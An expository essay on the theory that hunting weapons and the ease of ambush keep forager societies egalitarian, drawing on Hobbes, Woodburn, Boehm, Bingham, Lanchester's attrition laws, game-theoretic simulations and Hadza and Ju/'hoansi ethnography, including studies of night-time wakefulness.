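# Projectile weapons, ambush and killability as an explanation of forager egalitarianism

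## What the theory says and where it came from

Foragers live by hunting, gathering and fishing, without farming or herding. Anthropologists have described many forager groups, mostly small and often on the move, in which nobody can make another adult obey an order. One explanation is that every man in such a group has a hunting weapon, such as a bow or spear, so a man who tried to rule the others would have to sleep among people who could kill him. Killability here means that a few others can kill an individual at little risk to themselves.

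In *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, Hawkes points out that all the great apes have male dominance hierarchies, while many mobile hunter-gatherers have no political hierarchy. Apes have dominant males without having wealth, which counts against an older explanation that foragers lack rulers because nobody can accumulate the wealth needed to rule. According to Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019), in *Zoon politikon*, the chimpanzee political order works largely to pass resources up to the top males, who gain their rank by fighting and building alliances. Human ancestors probably started with a similar order, so at some point dominant males lost their position.

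In this debate, a society is called "egalitarian" if no adult (in many accounts, no adult man) can command others or take their goods by force. People in such a society still differ in skill, reputation and influence, and some of them lead. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) state in *Fiercely Egalitarian* that no society with this label is equal in every domain of life. The qualification about men matters for the weapons theory because the weapons are mostly men's, so the theory explains, at best, why men do not rule other men.

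Not all foragers are egalitarian. In 1982 the anthropologist James Woodburn made the usual distinction, between immediate-return and delayed-return societies. People in immediate-return societies eat their food within days of getting it, carry light tools and hold little storable wealth. Delayed-return societies, where ranks are common, give people rights over boats, nets, beehives or stored food, and often over the marriages of their female kin. Gintis and colleagues concede that most real cases lie between the two. When Thomson and colleagues searched a large ethnographic database for passages on status among foragers worldwide, the first 400 paragraphs they coded contained little about equality and more often described some kind of hierarchy, though they warn that their search terms may have skewed the result. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticises the related habit of treating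 the strong egalitarianism of some modern foragers as the condition of the earliest humans. A theory therefore needs to explain why many foragers have no rulers, and a good one should also account for those who do.

### The chain of claims

A man easily makes his own hunting weapons from materials that anyone may collect, so nobody can keep them from the rest. A weapon that kills a large animal also kills a large man, even if the person using it is weak. Camps have no walls or guards, and everyone has to sleep and sometimes walk out alone, so a few people can kill any one person at low risk. Someone who would like to dominate the camp knows this and holds back. If he does not, the others drive him out or kill him.

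Christopher Boehm, an American anthropologist, used the name "reverse dominance hierarchy" for an arrangement in which the ordinary members of a group jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. Coalitionary enforcement is a broader term that covers any case of several individuals acting together to punish or restrain another. Most of it is mild. People mock a boaster, ignore a man who gives orders, or move camp without him. Gintis and colleagues describe a sequence in which the group warns an offender, then punishes him, then shuns him, and if all this fails, delegates one member, usually a close relative of the offender, to kill him.

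The argument also assumes that people would take more if they could. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) describes an experiment among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, in which players could give food to a partner or take it from them. Of those who began with more than their partner, 40.9% shared and 30% took even more. Of those who began with less, 58.8% took from their partner, often leaving themselves with more than half. The results were roughly equal only when the worse-off player could take. As the theory assumes, these players cared about having more than others, but the game provides no evidence about whether weapons are what holds such people back.

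### A secret killer or an armed group

The theory includes two mechanisms. In Woodburn's version, a single aggrieved man can do the killing alone. Every man, however weak or inept, has "the means to kill secretly anyone perceived as a threat", so holding conspicuous wealth or power is dangerous. In the version put forward by Boehm and the biologist Paul Bingham, several people act together, and they can do it openly because each of them faces little risk.

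A lone killer needs nobody's agreement. The threat of lone killing protects an unpopular man as well as a popular one, since either could take revenge. But a lone killer may just as easily kill a rival in love as a bully, and fear of him also restrains people who might stand up to a bully. Members of a group must first talk, agree on who the offender is and trust one another to go through with the killing. They can target domination in particular, but they can also turn on anyone the majority dislikes. One would expect the threat of lone killing to make everyone wary and polite, and the threat of group killing to produce a lot of gossip. The risk of revenge also differs. The dead man's brothers have bows too, and a lone killer must reckon with them, whereas a killing that the whole camp has approved leaves them with few allies. The two mechanisms mix when a relative carries out the group's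 decision, since one man does the killing with everyone's consent.

Projectile weapons and ambush are also distinct. A projectile weapon, such as a thrown stone, a thrown spear or an arrow, wounds at a distance. It matters most when the target is awake and able to hit back, because it keeps the attackers out of his reach. An ambush is an attack on someone who is unaware, alone or asleep and so cannot fight back at first. It doesn't require a projectile weapon, since a hand-held rock is enough to kill someone who is asleep.

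Surprise alone does not seem to be enough to make killing easy. Gintis and colleagues contrast the human sleeper with a male chimpanzee, who wakes when attacked and fights, largely unharmed by the surprise. They cite cases in which three or four males attacked another for twenty minutes and failed to kill him. They also note that wild chimpanzees do sometimes kill high-ranking males in large coalitions, so the difference is in how hard it is to kill. A human attacker, unlike a chimpanzee, can kill with the first blow. That takes an object in the hand, but the object does not have to be thrown. If the theory relies mainly on ambush, killability could be as old as clubs and heavy stones, and the human talent for throwing matters little. If it relies mainly on open killing by a group, throwing is central and the date depends on when people became good at it.

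### Hobbes and the opposite conclusion

The theory's central premise is much older than the anthropology. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes granted that some men are plainly stronger than others, but argued that the weakest can still kill the strongest, by "secret machination" or by "confederacy" with others in the same danger. Hobbes's sentence contains both modern versions of the theory.

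From there Hobbes argued that war follows. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two men who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Each knows that the other could kill him, so it is reasonable to strike first and to master as many others as he can, until he sees no one left with the power to endanger him. Hobbes called this mistrust "diffidence" and listed it with competition for gain and concern for reputation as the causes of quarrel. Without a common power to keep everyone in awe, people live in a state of war, by which he meant a known readiness to fight, not constant fighting. He believed that many peoples of America lived this way in his own day.

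The forager theorists share a premise with Hobbes but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The outcome depends on whether a man who knows his neighbours could kill him strikes first or avoids provoking them. Hobbes's example suggests one reason the response could vary. His invader comes for someone who has planted, sown, built or occupied a convenient place, and immediate-return foragers have little of that kind to seize. They can also leave. A second reason applies only to the group version, in which a camp that acts together against a bully is itself a common power, able to overawe any single member though no one person holds it. The lone version lacks such a power, so on its own it does little to solve Hobbes's problem.

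Hobbes did not mention weapons at this point in the argument. Later writers had to, because chimpanzees can also form confederacies and still have dominant males. Something else must have made confederacy easy enough, or stealth deadly enough, for humans to overthrow such males permanently.

### From Woodburn to the present

The theory's argument about weapons comes from Woodburn's 1982 article. He treated weapons as one levelling mechanism among several, alongside the freedom to move between camps, open access to food and materials, and constant sharing. He wrote, "Effective protection against ambush is impossible", in a passage that Gintis and colleagues quote as the core of their own explanation.

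Boehm (1993) reviewed the levelling effects that other anthropologists had proposed for small societies, including gambling, nomadic movement, the ups and downs of cattle-keeping and accusations of witchcraft. He found them plausible but thought none could support a general theory. His own explanation, developed in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), emphasized intention. Boehm was struck by how vehemently hunter-gatherers and tribal peoples insist on living as political equals, and he argued that they deliberately hold ambitious individuals down. In his account, weapons make this easier, but the will to do it comes first. Bingham (1999) went furthest in the other direction. He argued that the ability to kill at a distance was the single cause of other distinctively human traits, because it let people punish others at little risk to themselves.

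Gintis and colleagues combined these ideas in a 2015 paper in *Current Anthropology*, which they updated for the 2019 version. They argue that walking upright freed the arms for making and using weapons. Fire and cooking brought meat to a central place, where people had to agree on how to divide it. Large game, injuries and bad luck made foragers depend on each other. Lethal weapons removed the advantage of physical strength, so leaders had to persuade people rather than force them. Followers gave good persuaders some extra matings and material benefits, so selection favoured language and intelligence over many generations. On this view, that selection partly explains the large human brain.

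The same paper explains why rulers came back. Stored wealth lets an ambitious man buy allies and pay guards, and dominance becomes worthwhile once its material gains exceed what they cost. It treats wealth as necessary but not sufficient, noting that states with a monopoly on force appeared only after a millennium of settled farming.

Gintis and colleagues say their case would be damaged by a primate species that lived in groups of several males and several females, had neither weapons nor a dominance hierarchy, and still suppressed would-be dominators. They find none. Muriquis, a South American monkey, come close to equality, but Gintis and colleagues exclude them because muriqui males hardly compete for mates and so have little to suppress. This exclusion is fair, though it makes a counterexample harder to find. A more serious difficulty is that, by their own account, no other primate society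 of this type has the human degree of mutual dependence either. They credit both dependence and weapons with removing the dominant male, but since humans differ from other primates in both, the comparison cannot show which was responsible.

Stibbard-Hawkes's chapter "Egalitarianism and democratized access to lethal weaponry", in Moreau's *Social inequality before farming?* (2020), calls the weapons argument "a neglected approach". It maps spears, spearthrowers and blowdarts across several continents and tabulates the difference in body weight between males and females in apes and fossil human relatives. The abstract of his later paper with von Rueden, *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (2025), instead attributes relative equality to demands for shares, risk pooling, status levelling, reputation, consensus decisions and moving away, and does not list weapons. The two accounts may be compatible,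 since a demand for meat may carry more force when the man making it has a bow, but the omission suggests that weapons are at most a background condition of daily life.

### What each claim predicts

The claims in the chain can fail separately, and each one calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every man has a lethal weapon | In egalitarian camps nobody controls the weapons, the poison or the materials | Camps where a few men control the weapons and still cannot command |
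| Weapons cancel out strength | Weak men appear among the killers and strong men among the victims | Homicide records in which the stronger man nearly always wins |
| Nobody can guard against attack | Rulers appear where guards, walls or paid followers do | Men who rule for years in open camps without protection |
| Killing costs the killers little | Attackers seldom suffer wounds or revenge | Frequent deaths among attackers, or long feuds afterwards |
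| Would-be dominators hold back, leave or die | People give fear of attack as a reason for modesty, and groups expel or kill bullies | Camps that stay equal although nobody fears violence or uses it |
| Weapons came before equality | Fossil signs of fighting between males decline after usable weapons appear | The same signs decline long before any such weapon |

The claim that weapons make killing low-risk for the attackers looks doubtful in one respect. Gintis and colleagues themselves note that hunting weapons quickly make quarrels among foragers lethal, and that even an outnumbered victim can inflict casualties. A bow makes both the attackers and their target more dangerous, so keeping the attackers' risk low depends heavily on surprise or numbers.

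The claim about restraint is the hardest to test, because a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. A camp may go fifty years without a killing because everyone fears the arrows, but rival explanations predict the same calm. Thomson and colleagues coded 666 observations from four African forager groups and listed six mechanisms that keep people equal, including moving camp, sharing, consensus and leadership without coercion. In the three groups closest to the immediate-return type, they also found people forming coalitions to put down hierarchical behaviour. This fits Boehm's account well, but it does not show that the coalitions worked because their members could kill. Showing that would require societies in which people can move and share freely but only some of them are armed, or in which everyone is armed and nobody can leave.

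## Models of how weapons change the cost of killing

Bringing down a bully benefits the whole camp, but the risk falls on whoever does it. A man who stays out of the fight gets the same benefit without the danger. Economists call him a free rider, someone who enjoys a joint benefit without helping to produce it. If everyone does the same, the bully stays. In *Human uniqueness: A general theory* (1999), Bingham proposed that humans overcame this problem through accurate, forceful throwing and clubbing, which he thought arose about two million years ago. These abilities made punishment less dangerous for each punisher because several could share the risk.

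### Striking together

An attacker without a weapon has to come within reach of the victim. Only a few attackers fit around one victim, and the first to arrive faces the most danger. Stone-throwers standing ten metres away can all throw at once, while the target can fight back against only one at a time. Bingham, Souza and Blitz (2013), in *Social Complexity and the Bow in the Prehistoric North American Record*, give the rule that the risk to each attacker falls with the square of the attackers' numerical superiority. If 100 people attack 10, each runs a hundredth of the risk of a duel, and if 100 attack one, a ten-thousandth. A camp of a few families cannot gather 100 archers, but by the same rule, five people attacking one would still each run only a twenty-fifth of the risk of a duel.

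Okada and Bingham (2008), in *Human uniqueness, self-interest and social cooperation*, modelled the argument using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They concluded that individuals with conflicting interests, including unrelated individuals, can keep cooperating only in a species whose members can threaten each other with very little risk or effort. When they can, coercion benefits the coercer immediately, by preventing a loss or bringing him something in return, so nobody has to be public-spirited or wait for a later reward.

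Their model depends on the attackers acting at the same time. If ten men attack one after another, each fights a duel. If all ten throw at once, the target may get one throw in reply, and each attacker has only a one in ten chance of being the man he aims at. Weapons that work from many body lengths away make this timing easy. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) gives an example from the Mae Enga, who are farmers in New Guinea. An alert man there can dodge a single arrow shot from more than a few dozen yards, so the main danger in battle comes from the number of arrows in the air at once.

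### Lanchester's two laws

Bingham's rule comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who in 1916 published equations for the losses of two forces in battle. Let m be the number of attackers and a their individual effectiveness, the rate at which each puts opponents out of action. Let n and b be the same quantities for the defenders, and let m₀ and n₀ be the starting numbers.

The linear law holds when fighters can only meet one to one, as in a narrow pass. If l pairs are fighting at any moment, the attackers lose b × l men per unit of time and the defenders lose a × l. Dividing one rate by the other removes l, and adding up the losses over the whole fight gives

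a(m₀ − m) = b(n₀ − n)

A side's strength is then its effectiveness times its number.

The square law holds when everyone can strike at anyone. The attackers lose b × n men per unit of time and the defenders lose a × m, since every man on one side adds to the losses of the other. The same steps now give

a(m₀² − m²) = b(n₀² − n²)

and strength is effectiveness times the square of the number.

Suppose five attackers of effectiveness 1 face one man of effectiveness 3. If they fight him one at a time, the linear law applies and 5 − m = 3, where m is the number of attackers left, so he kills three of them before he dies. If they all strike at once, the square law applies and 25 − m² = 3. Then m is the square root of 22, about 4.7, so they lose about 0.3 of a man, or roughly one death in every three such attacks. The table gives the results for parties of other sizes against the same man.

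| Attackers | Attackers' deaths, linear law | Risk to each | Attackers' deaths, square law | Risk to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (the man survives) | 100% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.55 | 18% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.31 | 6% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.15 | 1.5% |

Under the linear law a larger party spreads the same three deaths more thinly. Under the square law it also suffers fewer deaths.

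This difference affects the free-rider problem. If the attackers share what they gain by killing the man, then under the linear law, going from five attackers to ten halves both each man's risk and his share, so a killing that is not worth it for five is not worth it for ten. Under the square law, the same change halves his share but cuts his risk to a quarter. With enough attackers, the killing is worth the risk, so coercion can be in each attacker's own interest. This reasoning applies better to seizing a cheat's meat than to removing a bully, because the attackers can keep the meat for themselves, whereas men who stay out of the attack also benefit when the bully is gone. Bingham and colleagues hold that the tactics of projectile weapons avoid this further free-rider problem, but a 6% risk of death is still greater than the risk of staying out.

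Neither law allows for ambush. Johnson and MacKay point out that where weapons do not kill instantly, the units can be injuries instead of lives. With injuries as the unit, the square law can account for surprise. If the first arrows use up half the man's capacity before he reacts, he starts the fight at 0.5, and the attackers' expected loss drops from 0.31 to 0.08, which is less than a group of ten would lose without surprise. If he dies before he can fight back, the attackers lose nothing under either law.

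Surprise can also make up for a lack of companions. One man of effectiveness 1 would lose an open fight against a man of effectiveness 3. If his first arrow halves his opponent's capacity, the equation becomes 1 − m² = 0.75, so m = 0.5 and he wins with half his strength left. A camp has few men to call on, so surprise probably helps attackers more than extra numbers could.

These sums are only illustrations. Lanchester wrote about large forces, whose losses can be treated as continuous, but a small group loses whole people. Even for armies, Johnson and MacKay call the evidence for the square law scant. Most battles come closer to the linear law, because the outnumbered side can usually limit its disadvantage, such as by fighting shoulder to shoulder or in a narrow place. Johnson and MacKay think small raids fit the square law better, since a lone victim has nobody to guard his back. But they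 are writing about fighting between groups, and they note that social and ritual mechanisms temper killing within groups.

Unarmed attackers can also gang up, until perhaps three or four surround the victim, which weakens the case for projectiles. If only three of the five can reach the man of effectiveness 3 at any moment, and others step in for the fallen, the attackers' expected loss rises from the square law's 0.3 deaths to 0.5. That is still far below the linear law's three deaths, so crowding can't be the main obstacle that throwing removed.

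A better argument for projectiles is that strength gives little protection against them. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, proposed changing the equations for animals so that a group's death rate falls as its members' fighting ability rises. In a grapple, the strength that lets a man hurt others also protects him. If it protects him much less from arrows, bows reduce his advantage more than clubs would, even when the number of attackers is the same.

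### A simulation of deadly quarrels

Lanchester's equations describe a single fight. Phillips, Li and Kendall (2014), in *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, asked what happens over many generations if uncooperative people get into more deadly fights than others do. ("Extra-somatic" means not part of the body.) They used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets three points, and if both defect, each gets one. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the cooperator gets none. Defecting earns more points on any single move, but cooperation can earn more over a long series.

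Each round began with eight strategies drawn at random from a list of 25, with five players using each. Phillips and colleagues classed 14 of the 25 strategies as cooperative and 11 as non-cooperative. In each of the round's 100 generations, the 40 players met each other and left copies of themselves in proportion to their points. In the version with weapons, a dispute broke out whenever a player's own defections and those of his opponents added up to 200, and each party then had a 0.05 chance of elimination. The modellers chose these values so that a player has an even chance of elimination over an average lifetime in a population where everybody always defects.

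With weapons, cooperative strategies lasted an average of 5.6 generations longer, and non-cooperative ones 8.8 generations less. Always Cooperate gained the most, going from 24.3 generations to 47.7. Without weapons, it did worst of the cooperative strategies because other strategies exploit it. When the modellers raised the chance of elimination to 0.15, Always Cooperate lasted 58.4 generations, longer than any other cooperative strategy.

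Forgiving strategies also did well. Generous Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move but sometimes overlooks a defection, gained 11.7 generations. Grim, which never cooperates again once an opponent has defected, lost 1.6. Grim's loss is a problem for a theory about punishment, because Grim punishes defectors, and its retaliation counts towards the next dispute just as the original defection did. In this game weapons favour players who avoid quarrels, but not players who confront cheats.

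Phillips and colleagues nevertheless treat Always Cooperate as equivalent to "strong reciprocity", a willingness to cooperate unconditionally and to punish cheats even when doing so leaves one worse off. They reason that the strategy always cooperates and that its disputes endanger both sides. But a player who always cooperates never decides to punish anyone. He ends up in disputes because his opponents' defections raise the count to the level that triggers one.

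A larger problem is that the model assumes the equality that killability is supposed to explain. Both parties to a dispute run the same risk, regardless of who is stronger or who started it. The version without weapons has no lethal disputes, so the simulation compares equal danger with no danger, rather than with a world in which the strong kill the weak. Any hazard that grew with the number of defections would probably give much the same result. Players cannot form coalitions, choose whom to fight or catch an opponent asleep, so the simulation tests neither Bingham's mechanism nor killing by a lone attacker.

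The paper answers part of this criticism by arguing that, although people surely differed in their skill with weapons, weapons act so quickly that even the most skilled would not have been immune. That may well be right, but everyone being at some risk is a weaker condition than everyone being at equal risk. A bully who wins nine fights in ten is at risk in each one, but he could still rule for some time before losing.

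### Weapons arm both sides

In Lanchester's equations, if weapons make everyone, including the bully, ten times as deadly, the relative strength of the two sides and their losses stay the same, and the fight only ends sooner. Weapons therefore reduce the attackers' losses only if they narrow the gap between strong and weak, let more people strike at once, or make the first blow decisive. For example, if the bully is three times as deadly as each attacker without bows but only equally deadly with them, the square law predicts that bows reduce the losses of five attackers from about 0.3 of a man to 0.1. This assumes that the bully is alone and does not shoot first.

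In *Larger groups may alleviate collective action problems*, Hwang (2009) questioned the assumption that a cheat fights alone. Bingham's square law helps punishers when many of them face a single cheat, but cheats can concentrate their attacks too. In Hwang's example, half the population defects by contributing nothing to a common project, and each defector fights alone. Four punishers can then beat ten defectors, and eleven can beat a hundred. If the defectors fight together, it takes eleven punishers to beat ten.

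Hwang expected defectors to be worse than punishers at acting together, and proved that even a slight disadvantage is enough to keep defectors rare if the population is large. The population needed may be much larger than a forager camp. Defectors averaged 93% of a simulated population of 90, but 3% of one of 900. Phillips and colleagues give 15 to 50 people as the typical range for modern hunter-gatherer groups. Hwang's punishers do not use ambush, which might reduce the population needed, but the model offers little support for the idea that numbers alone would keep a small camp free of bullies.

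Kelly (2005), an anthropologist, argued in *The evolution of lethal intergroup violence* that throwing spears made attack more dangerous for the attacker. The primatologist Richard Wrangham had proposed that chimpanzees and humans both evolved to kill their neighbours when they outnumber them, because the risk is then small. Kelly replied that men who enter a neighbouring group's land cannot be sure that an armed hunter they see is alone, because hunters often stalk game silently in pairs or teams. A single hidden hunter who knows the ground can shoot one intruder and run to alert the others, with almost no risk to himself.

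Kelly's main case is the Andaman Islanders, foragers in the Bay of Bengal. Thirteen encounters in colonial records left six people dead and five seriously wounded. In 1863 two Andamanese guides begged a British patrol to turn back, and one acted out an arrow piercing the officer's heart. The patrol had firearms and was large by local standards, but neither advantage was much use against an unseen archer.

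On Kelly's account, the outcome depends on who detects whom first, and weapons increase the advantage of the undetected side. Intruders have to move while defenders can lie still, so spears favoured defence, and neighbouring groups did better to form friendly relations. Attackers regained the advantage when people began to raid settlements at dawn. In these raids, all the attackers are armed but fewer than half of the people they attack are, and the attackers typically lose few men or none. Kelly found such raids rare or absent among foragers with the simplest social organisation, and linked their spread to societies divided into larger kin groups.

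Kelly wrote about fights between groups, and conditions inside a camp are closer to those of the dawn raid. People who plan to kill a bully don't have to cross unfamiliar ground. They know where he sleeps and when he goes out alone, and they look like ordinary neighbours until the last moment. Kelly's argument about detection therefore supports the killability theory here, but it applies equally to the bully. He knows where everyone else sleeps, and if he hears talk against him, he has a strong reason to act first. When surprise attacks carry little risk, whoever moves early has the advantage, whatever his motive. Without further assumptions, this leads back to Hobbes's state of war, in which people attack because they expect others to attack them.

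### Allies, avengers and agreement

Whether easy killing protects ordinary people depends heavily on who has allies. Under the square law, with equal weapons and no surprise, five attackers lose about 0.1 of a man to a lone target, but one whole man if the target has two loyal friends. If he has four, neither side wins. The square law also applies to a tyrant's followers, so the theory requires that a would-be ruler cannot keep a following. Weapons do not ensure this, so something else must, such as the lack of stored wealth to pay followers with or the ease with which they can leave him.

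Killers remain in danger even after a successful ambush, because the victim's brothers can wait for months and then ambush them in turn. Weapons that make killing less risky do the same for revenge. The main risk to those who kill a bully may therefore be a later ambush, which neither Lanchester's laws nor the prisoner's dilemma model includes.

Kelly describes a custom that could limit revenge. In forager societies without larger kin groups, people think it right to kill a killer, but not his sister or child. Some kinsmen may help the avenger, and the killer cannot depend on anyone to defend him. A man who murders for his own ends therefore faces his avengers more or less alone, which gives even a bully a reason to hold back. The same custom endangers people who kill a bully, unless his family accepts the killing. This would explain why, in the sequence that Gintis and colleagues describe,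 the person who kills an offender is usually his close relative. Where whole kin groups are held responsible for their members' actions, any relative of the killer is a legitimate target, and one execution can start a feud.

People have to agree on the target to win over the family and find enough attackers. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) considers this agreement more important than weapons. He argues that better weapons reduce the cost of killing but are not vital, since wolves and chimpanzees kill members of other groups without any. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), he adds that people can execute someone by hanging, drowning or throwing him off a precipice. On his account, humans gained the ability to identify a victim among themselves, make a plan and carry it out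 so that even an intimidating fighter has little chance. This fits the worked case, in which surprise lowered the attackers' losses with or without a projectile.

*The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017) describes a simulation that, unlike the prisoner's dilemma model, includes coalitions. People in it gossip to strengthen friendships and judge whom they can trust. This makes it easier to act against an offender, but takes time away from hunting and sleep. The modellers therefore limited the size of a workable coalition to around 150, a figure they took from earlier estimates. Above that limit, the population split into rival coalitions, which they say can lead to war, migration or the return of chiefs. In a camp of 50, well below the limit, secrecy is more likely to be the problem than size, because the target and his relatives also hear the gossip.

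The target a group agrees on may not be a bully. Bingham and colleagues expect the majority to decide what counts as cheating wherever many people hold weapons. They argue that in prehistoric North America the bow, which had two to three times the range of the spear-thrower, allowed people to cooperate on roughly three times the scale. The societies they describe built large mounds and, in some cases, settlements of perhaps 10,000 people. Their theory explains how large a cooperating group can become, but it does not imply that the group's members will be equal.

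Wrangham draws the harsher conclusion that men who could jointly kill a bully gained power over the whole group, and that people became more conformist for fear of them. The weapons that let a coalition kill bullies at low risk also let it kill anyone it dislikes and rule by terror. Its members still sleep in the same camp as everyone else, and a man who helps kill a bully one year can become the target the next if he starts giving orders. This danger restrains him only as long as people form a new coalition against each offender and nobody commands a permanent one.

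## What ethnographers report about weapons and fear in forager camps

Even if a camp could easily kill a bully, the threat restrains him only if he believes it. In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), Woodburn argued that foragers do live with the fear of being killed, relying mainly on his observations of the Hadza of northern Tanzania.

The Hadza numbered about 750 when Hawkes described them in 2000. They live in dry, hilly savannah near Lake Eyasi, where men hunt large animals with bows and poisoned arrows and women gather plant foods. According to Hawkes, Hadza men and boys always travel armed, like the men of every other hunting people known to ethnographers.

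### Woodburn's argument

Woodburn reports that a Hadza man who feels wronged can simply leave for another camp, or may turn violent if the grievance is strong enough. His hunting weapons kill people as well as game. In an open fight the other man can at least retaliate, but the Hadza recognise that someone might also shoot a man while he sleeps in camp or ambush him when he hunts alone in the bush. Woodburn saw no effective protection against either.

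He concluded that weapons limit exploitation, because a man who takes another's wife or belongings gives that man a reason to kill him. He also concluded that weapons level differences directly. Wealth, power and prestige cause envy, so a man who has conspicuously more of them is in danger even if he has wronged nobody. Revenge for a wrong is common enough to make the first conclusion plausible. The second holds only if people believe that envy alone can lead to murder, which is harder to document. But only the second would explain why foragers avoid standing out as well as bullying others.

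In this account, equality is a by-product of each man looking after his own safety, and nobody has to want an equal society. Boehm, by contrast, thought that foragers deliberately restrain ambitious men.

Weapons were only one of Woodburn's levelling mechanisms, and their effect depends on the others. A Hadza man has no stored wealth to pay guards with, and people settle many quarrels by moving away before anyone uses a weapon. Weapons probably matter most when moving away does not settle a quarrel, such as when two men want the same woman.

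Hadza men gamble for metal-headed and poisoned arrows, knives and stone pipes, and they press a winner to keep playing until he loses. The game therefore keeps the deadliest arrows moving between men. They do not stake their bows or plain wooden arrows, so even a man who keeps losing stays armed.

### Bows, spears and blowdarts

Older explanations of forager equality relied on sharing and the lack of wealth, and gave weapons only a small role. This lends some support to Stibbard-Hawkes's complaint that weapons have been neglected. Thomson and colleagues group his 2020 chapter with the work of Boehm and the anthropologist Bruce Knauft, as models of how an ape-like hierarchy gave way to equality.

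The maps in the chapter in Moreau's volume show where people had spears, spearthrowers and blowdarts. The chapter's title refers to "democratized access", which requires more than the presence of a weapon. A map of blowdart use does not show whether every man could get the poison, or whether the people who used blowdarts were equals.

These weapons also differ in how much they reduce the advantage of strength. A hand spear favours a strong man. A spearthrower uses leverage to add speed, but a stronger man still throws harder. A blowdart does little damage by itself and relies on poison and aim, so a weak man can kill with it almost as easily as a strong one. If weapons explain equality, poison should matter more than range, at least for killings within a camp, where the attacker can get close.

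### Fear as a reason people give

The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, whom older books call the !Kung, hunt with light arrows that kill by poison. The poison, made from beetle grubs, can take a day or more to kill a large antelope. A man hit by such an arrow may have time to shoot back, so a quarrel can kill people on both sides. Elizabeth Marshall Thomas, who lived with Kalahari foragers in the 1950s, wrote in *The Harmless People* (1959) that they could not risk fighting one another because their only real weapon was a poison with no antidote.

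This testimony clearly shows that people fear weapons. That fear explains why they keep the peace, but it doesn't explain why they are equal, since a ruler might also benefit from subjects who are afraid to fight.

In 1969 the anthropologist Richard Lee reported another Ju/'hoansi statement that connects fear with equality more directly. A man told him that people belittle a good hunter's meat because the hunter's pride might one day make him kill somebody. In the killability theory the proud man fears the camp, whereas in this account the camp's members fear him and ridicule him before he becomes dangerous. Weapons give them a reason to keep him modest, but the statement includes no threat to kill him.

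Fear did not always prevent violence. Fieldwork among the Ju/'hoansi between 1963 and 1969 documented 81 disputes. Ten were serious arguments without blows, 34 were fights without weapons, and 37 involved weapons. Nobody had the authority to separate the fighters or impose a settlement. This suggests that frequent killing may be a result of equality as well as a support for it, because people without rulers have to settle quarrels themselves.

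Knauft's *Homicide among the Gebusi of New Guinea* compares violence among the Gebusi, who had one of the highest homicide rates then reported, with that of very egalitarian peoples, including the !Kung, the Hadza and the Central Eskimo. The comparison shows that equality and frequent killing can exist together, but not that the killing is aimed at people who try to dominate.

Testimony can establish that people fear one another's weapons and take this into account. It is much weaker evidence that the fear makes them equal, because nobody in these camps can report how people would behave without bows. Killings, such as the joint killing of /Twi, a Ju/'hoansi man, show that a camp can carry out the threat, but not whether fear of it makes people equal.

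### Who is awake at night

Woodburn's claim about sleepers is easier to check. In *Chronotype variation drives night-time sentinel-like behaviour in hunter–gatherers* (2017), Samson, Crittenden and colleagues measured how often everyone in a Hadza camp slept at the same time. Over 20 nights, 33 healthy adults (21 women and 12 men) wore wrist monitors that recorded movement minute by minute, with up to 22 people wearing them on any one night.

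The Hadza did not post guards, but sleep monitors scored everyone as asleep in only 18 of the 13,408 minutes (about 0.13%) between the first person falling asleep and the last one waking. The median number awake was eight. People went to bed and got up at different times, older people tended to keep earlier hours, and most people woke repeatedly during the night.

The median of eight may overstate how many people are awake in the middle of the night, and so how hard it would be for a killer to catch the camp asleep. The monitors measure movement and, as Samson and colleagues acknowledge, may record light sleep as wakefulness. The median also covers the evening, when some people have not yet gone to bed, and the early morning, when others are already up. The first person fell asleep at about half past eight on average, and the average person after ten.

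Samson and colleagues also compared their results with a simulation in which everyone kept the same hours but woke independently. In the simulation, everyone was asleep at once for an average of 44 minutes, with 95% of runs falling between 11 and 117 minutes. The observed 18 minutes are within that range, so the rarity of shared sleep needs no special explanation. However, the simulation did not account for the number of people awake, which averaged 8.65 in the observations and 5.07 in the simulation. This difference disappeared when the simulated sleepers kept different hours.

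In the simulations, smaller groups spent more time with everyone asleep. The camp had 22 huts averaging 3.4 sleepers each, or about 75 people including children, whereas the median Hadza local group has about 30. But people can evidently keep watch when they think they need to. Samson and colleagues pass on a report that on long hunting trips, parties of two or three San men (the San are Kalahari foragers who include the Ju/'hoansi) make sure one of them is always awake.

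Other studies differ on how broken forager sleep is. McKinnon, Shattuck and Samson (2022), in *Sound reasons for unsound sleep*, found that the Hadza spent an average of 2.44 hours awake after first falling asleep, compared with 0.69 hours for non-Hispanic white Americans. The two groups wore different monitors, which may account for part of the gap. *Gender differences in BaYaka forager sleep-wake patterns in forest and village contexts* also reports short, broken sleep among 51 foragers in the Republic of Congo. But *Shining evolutionary light on human sleep and sleep disorders* cites a study in which monitors seemed to show unbroken sleep at night in three hunter-gatherer populations.

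### Protectors or witnesses

A wakeful neighbour can protect a sleeper only if he recognises the danger in time. In the Hadza camp the nearest hut was about 13 metres away on average, so someone lying awake might hear an attacker. But because several people are awake on any night, a man walking past the huts is not unusual, especially if he lives in the camp.

A neighbour's voice may not wake a sleeper. McKinnon and colleagues describe an experiment in which sleeping people's brains distinguished familiar voices from unfamiliar ones. If this helps sleepers notice strangers, it would protect them less against neighbours.

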